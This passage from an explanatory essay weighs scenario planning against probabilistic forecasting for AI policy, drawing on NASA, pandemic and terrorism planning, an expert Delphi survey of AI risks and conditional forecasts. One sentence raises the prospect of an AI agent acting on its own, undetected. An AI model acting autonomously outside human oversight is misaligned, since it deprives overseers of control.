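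Another study followed NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre would coordinate the work of private companies and foreign agencies. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Yet the idea survived, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry. SpaceX, a private company, carried NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020.

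The planners had seen something that their leaders dismissed, but it is hard to know how much their scenarios contributed to NASA's decision to work with private companies. NASA had other reasons to do so, including the retirement of the space shuttle, and the researcher who led the study had spent more than three decades at the agency.

### Preparing for influenza and terrorism

Emergency planning offers another kind of evidence, because real emergencies have tested some of its scenarios. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting plans did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms.

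The first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's strategy dated from 2011 and focused on coping with the effects of influenza, not preventing its spread. Officials also relied on a single "reasonable worst case" for each threat. In the 2017 risk register, the worst case was up to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza but only up to 100 for a new infectious disease.

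Planners were right to prepare for influenza, which had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years, but wrong to treat it as representative of every pandemic disease. They could have varied a few features, such as whether people spread the disease before they feel ill and whether any existing drug works against it. Some combinations of these features would have shown the need for mass testing and contact tracing.

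But more scenarios might not have been enough. In 2016 health officials held an exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The inquiry found that the government had not learned enough from its past exercises. Making an official responsible for reporting on each recommendation a year later might have helped more than another scenario.

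The American case involved many scenarios that were too similar. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. This set skewed the national list of response capabilities.

The effect probably varied between response and prevention. A city needs ambulances and emergency shelters after either a bombing or an earthquake, so planning for one helps with the other. Prevention differs much more, because police intelligence can help stop a bombing but not an earthquake. Likewise, if 12 of 15 AI scenarios featured hostile hackers, a government would still learn that hospitals need backup systems, but it might never consider how to find an AI agent acting on its own.

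The set of scenarios did include a major hurricane, yet the response to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 was notoriously poor, and more than a thousand people died. The British and American cases show what narrow planning can miss, but nobody can observe how either country would have coped with a broader set.

### The dispute over probabilities

GO-Science worries that probabilities will lead officials to prepare only for the most likely scenario, and the UK's register illustrates this worry. Mengesha and colleagues add that some threats are never ranked. The risk assessment behind the register excludes threats with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year and emerging risks more than two years away. It also treats AI as a long-term pressure, not as a possible sudden emergency. A new kind of threat can therefore go unexamined because nobody can justify a probability for it.

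Without probabilities, though, it is hard to decide what to pay for. Suppose a government can afford one of two projects with the same cost. Backup systems for hospitals would save £600 million if AI-assisted cyberattacks become severe, and a retraining scheme would save £300 million if AI causes heavy job losses. The hospital systems are the better purchase on average if:

P(severe attacks) × 600 > P(heavy job losses) × 300

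The officials only have to judge whether severe attacks are more than half as likely as heavy job losses, so they don't need precise probabilities. An adviser who puts the chances of attacks and job losses at 10 and 15 percent would choose the hospital systems, and so would one who puts them at 30 and 40. An adviser who puts them at 5 and 25 would choose retraining. The advisers can then argue about how the two chances compare, since only that affects the decision.

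Some guides to scenario planning suggest choosing scenarios that are about equally likely, so that planners don't favour one. But this requires planners to estimate probabilities, and it would exclude an unlikely disaster that deserves some preparation. Robust choice avoids probabilities at first, but planners may still need them to choose between two robust policies that compete for the same money.

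Planners who use probabilities should attach them to broad outcomes rather than whole stories. Any detailed story has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, including Take-Off, the British scenario with the most capable AI. It is more useful to estimate the chance that AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task by 2030. A few detailed stories never cover every possibility, so their probabilities should not add up to 100 percent.

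### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is a way to collect such estimates from a group of experts. The experts answer questions anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the reasons and the spread of answers, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons can reveal that two people understood a question differently.

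In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

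The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
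| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, the average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

The combined probability would be only 10 percent if the same event would cause all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

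The averages also hide disagreement. Five experts who answer 0, 1, 1, 8 and 90 percent have the same average as five who all answer 20 percent. Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a planner should look at the spread before using the average.

The figures may well be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments estimated a probability of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe of about 800 million deaths. The study's threshold is also loose, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than a million deaths.

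The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, since a general tendency to overestimate would affect every risk. But it does not show which measures to spend money on, because the experts did not judge what each would cost or how well it would work. The exercise also does little to discover risks missing from the list, whereas scenario writers can look for them.

The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, on a five-point scale, more than 60 percent of answers matched the median and at least 90 percent were within one point of it. Experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Vulnerability is largely a question of fact, but who ought to be responsible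 is largely a question of values. AI specialists have no special authority on values, so a legislature should treat their ratings of responsibility as advice.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. The experts in the Delphi study made loose conditional forecasts, because each had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be. Asking about a specific policy would be more useful.

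The forecasting platform Metaculus combined scenarios with forecasting in 2023, working with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their two-day AI Pathways workshop included about 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and policy. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 around two uncertainties, one about how suddenly AI would advance and whether one actor would dominate, the other about whether laboratories and countries would cooperate. Specialists listed and ranked developments that could push the world toward each scenario. The organisers then identified policies that could affect the 20 or so most important, and turned these into forecasting questions.

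For one question, participants estimated the probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030. An actor counted if it had used at least a tenth as much computing power for training as the developer of the first transformative system. The estimates were 51 and 68 percent, depending on whether governments adopted policies to control AI hardware. The lower figure is presumably the one with the policies. An official can learn much more about the policies from these two estimates than from a single probability.

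The numbers are fragile because only five or six people, on average, answered each question. Some of the assumptions are also out of date. In one group's scenario, China was at least five years behind and had still not matched GPT-4 after 2026, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had matched it by 2025.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and a government is much more likely to pass a strict safety rule in the dangerous one.

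| Future | Chance of the rule | Chance of disaster with the rule | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The rule reduces the chance of disaster in both futures. But a forecaster who answers the conditional questions correctly will say:

- P(disaster, if the rule passes) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- P(disaster, if it does not pass) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

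The rule appears to cause disasters because governments mostly pass it when a disaster is already likely. Scenarios can avoid this problem. If the organisers ask for both forecasts within the dangerous future, the forecast chance of disaster is 30 percent with the rule and 40 percent without it, which shows the rule's benefit.

### RAND's proposal

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining the two methods in a similar way. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than design a plan around one date or percentage. A forecast can show which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for. Planners then develop responses, and forecasters estimate how different investments or diplomatic choices would change the outcome.

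According to Sarma and colleagues, officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a forecast alone does not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official told only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't know whether a new law would reduce that chance to 5 percent or leave it at 20.

They also suggest matching each decision to the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses. Spending on innovation should continue whatever the forecasts say. They propose a second signpost besides software projects of several weeks, which is when AI automates more than half of AI research. "Half" would first need a definition, since half of the tasks, half of the working hours and half of the useful results could be very different amounts.

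This division of labour is sensible, but it is a recommendation with no track record. Sarma and colleagues expect it to need direction from senior officials, because agencies rarely combine forecasts and planning on their own.

### Testing the method on AI policy

Of this evidence, only the Delphi study and AI Pathways concern AI directly, and both report opinions about events that have not happened. The findings of the transport experiments probably apply to AI in part, since an official reading an AI scenario is also likely to favour plans that suit it. The shift toward flexibility is less certain to apply, because the transport experts knew their roads and ports well and were planning 30 years ahead, whereas people new to AI may have to make decisions about it within months.

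Applying the lessons from influenza and terrorism to AI relies on analogy. Those lessons concern how governments prepare, which may change little from one threat to another. But unlike a virus, an AI company or a hostile state can study a rule and look for a way around it.

A government could get better evidence by running a trial. Suppose 40 policy teams each write a plan for AI in their own field. The organisers randomly assign 20 teams to work with the five British scenarios for a day, and give the other 20 the same facts in an ordinary briefing and the same amount of time. Outside reviewers, who don't know which teams used scenarios, then judge the plans against criteria fixed beforehand. Two years later, the organisers count how many plans needed emergency changes and what those changes cost.
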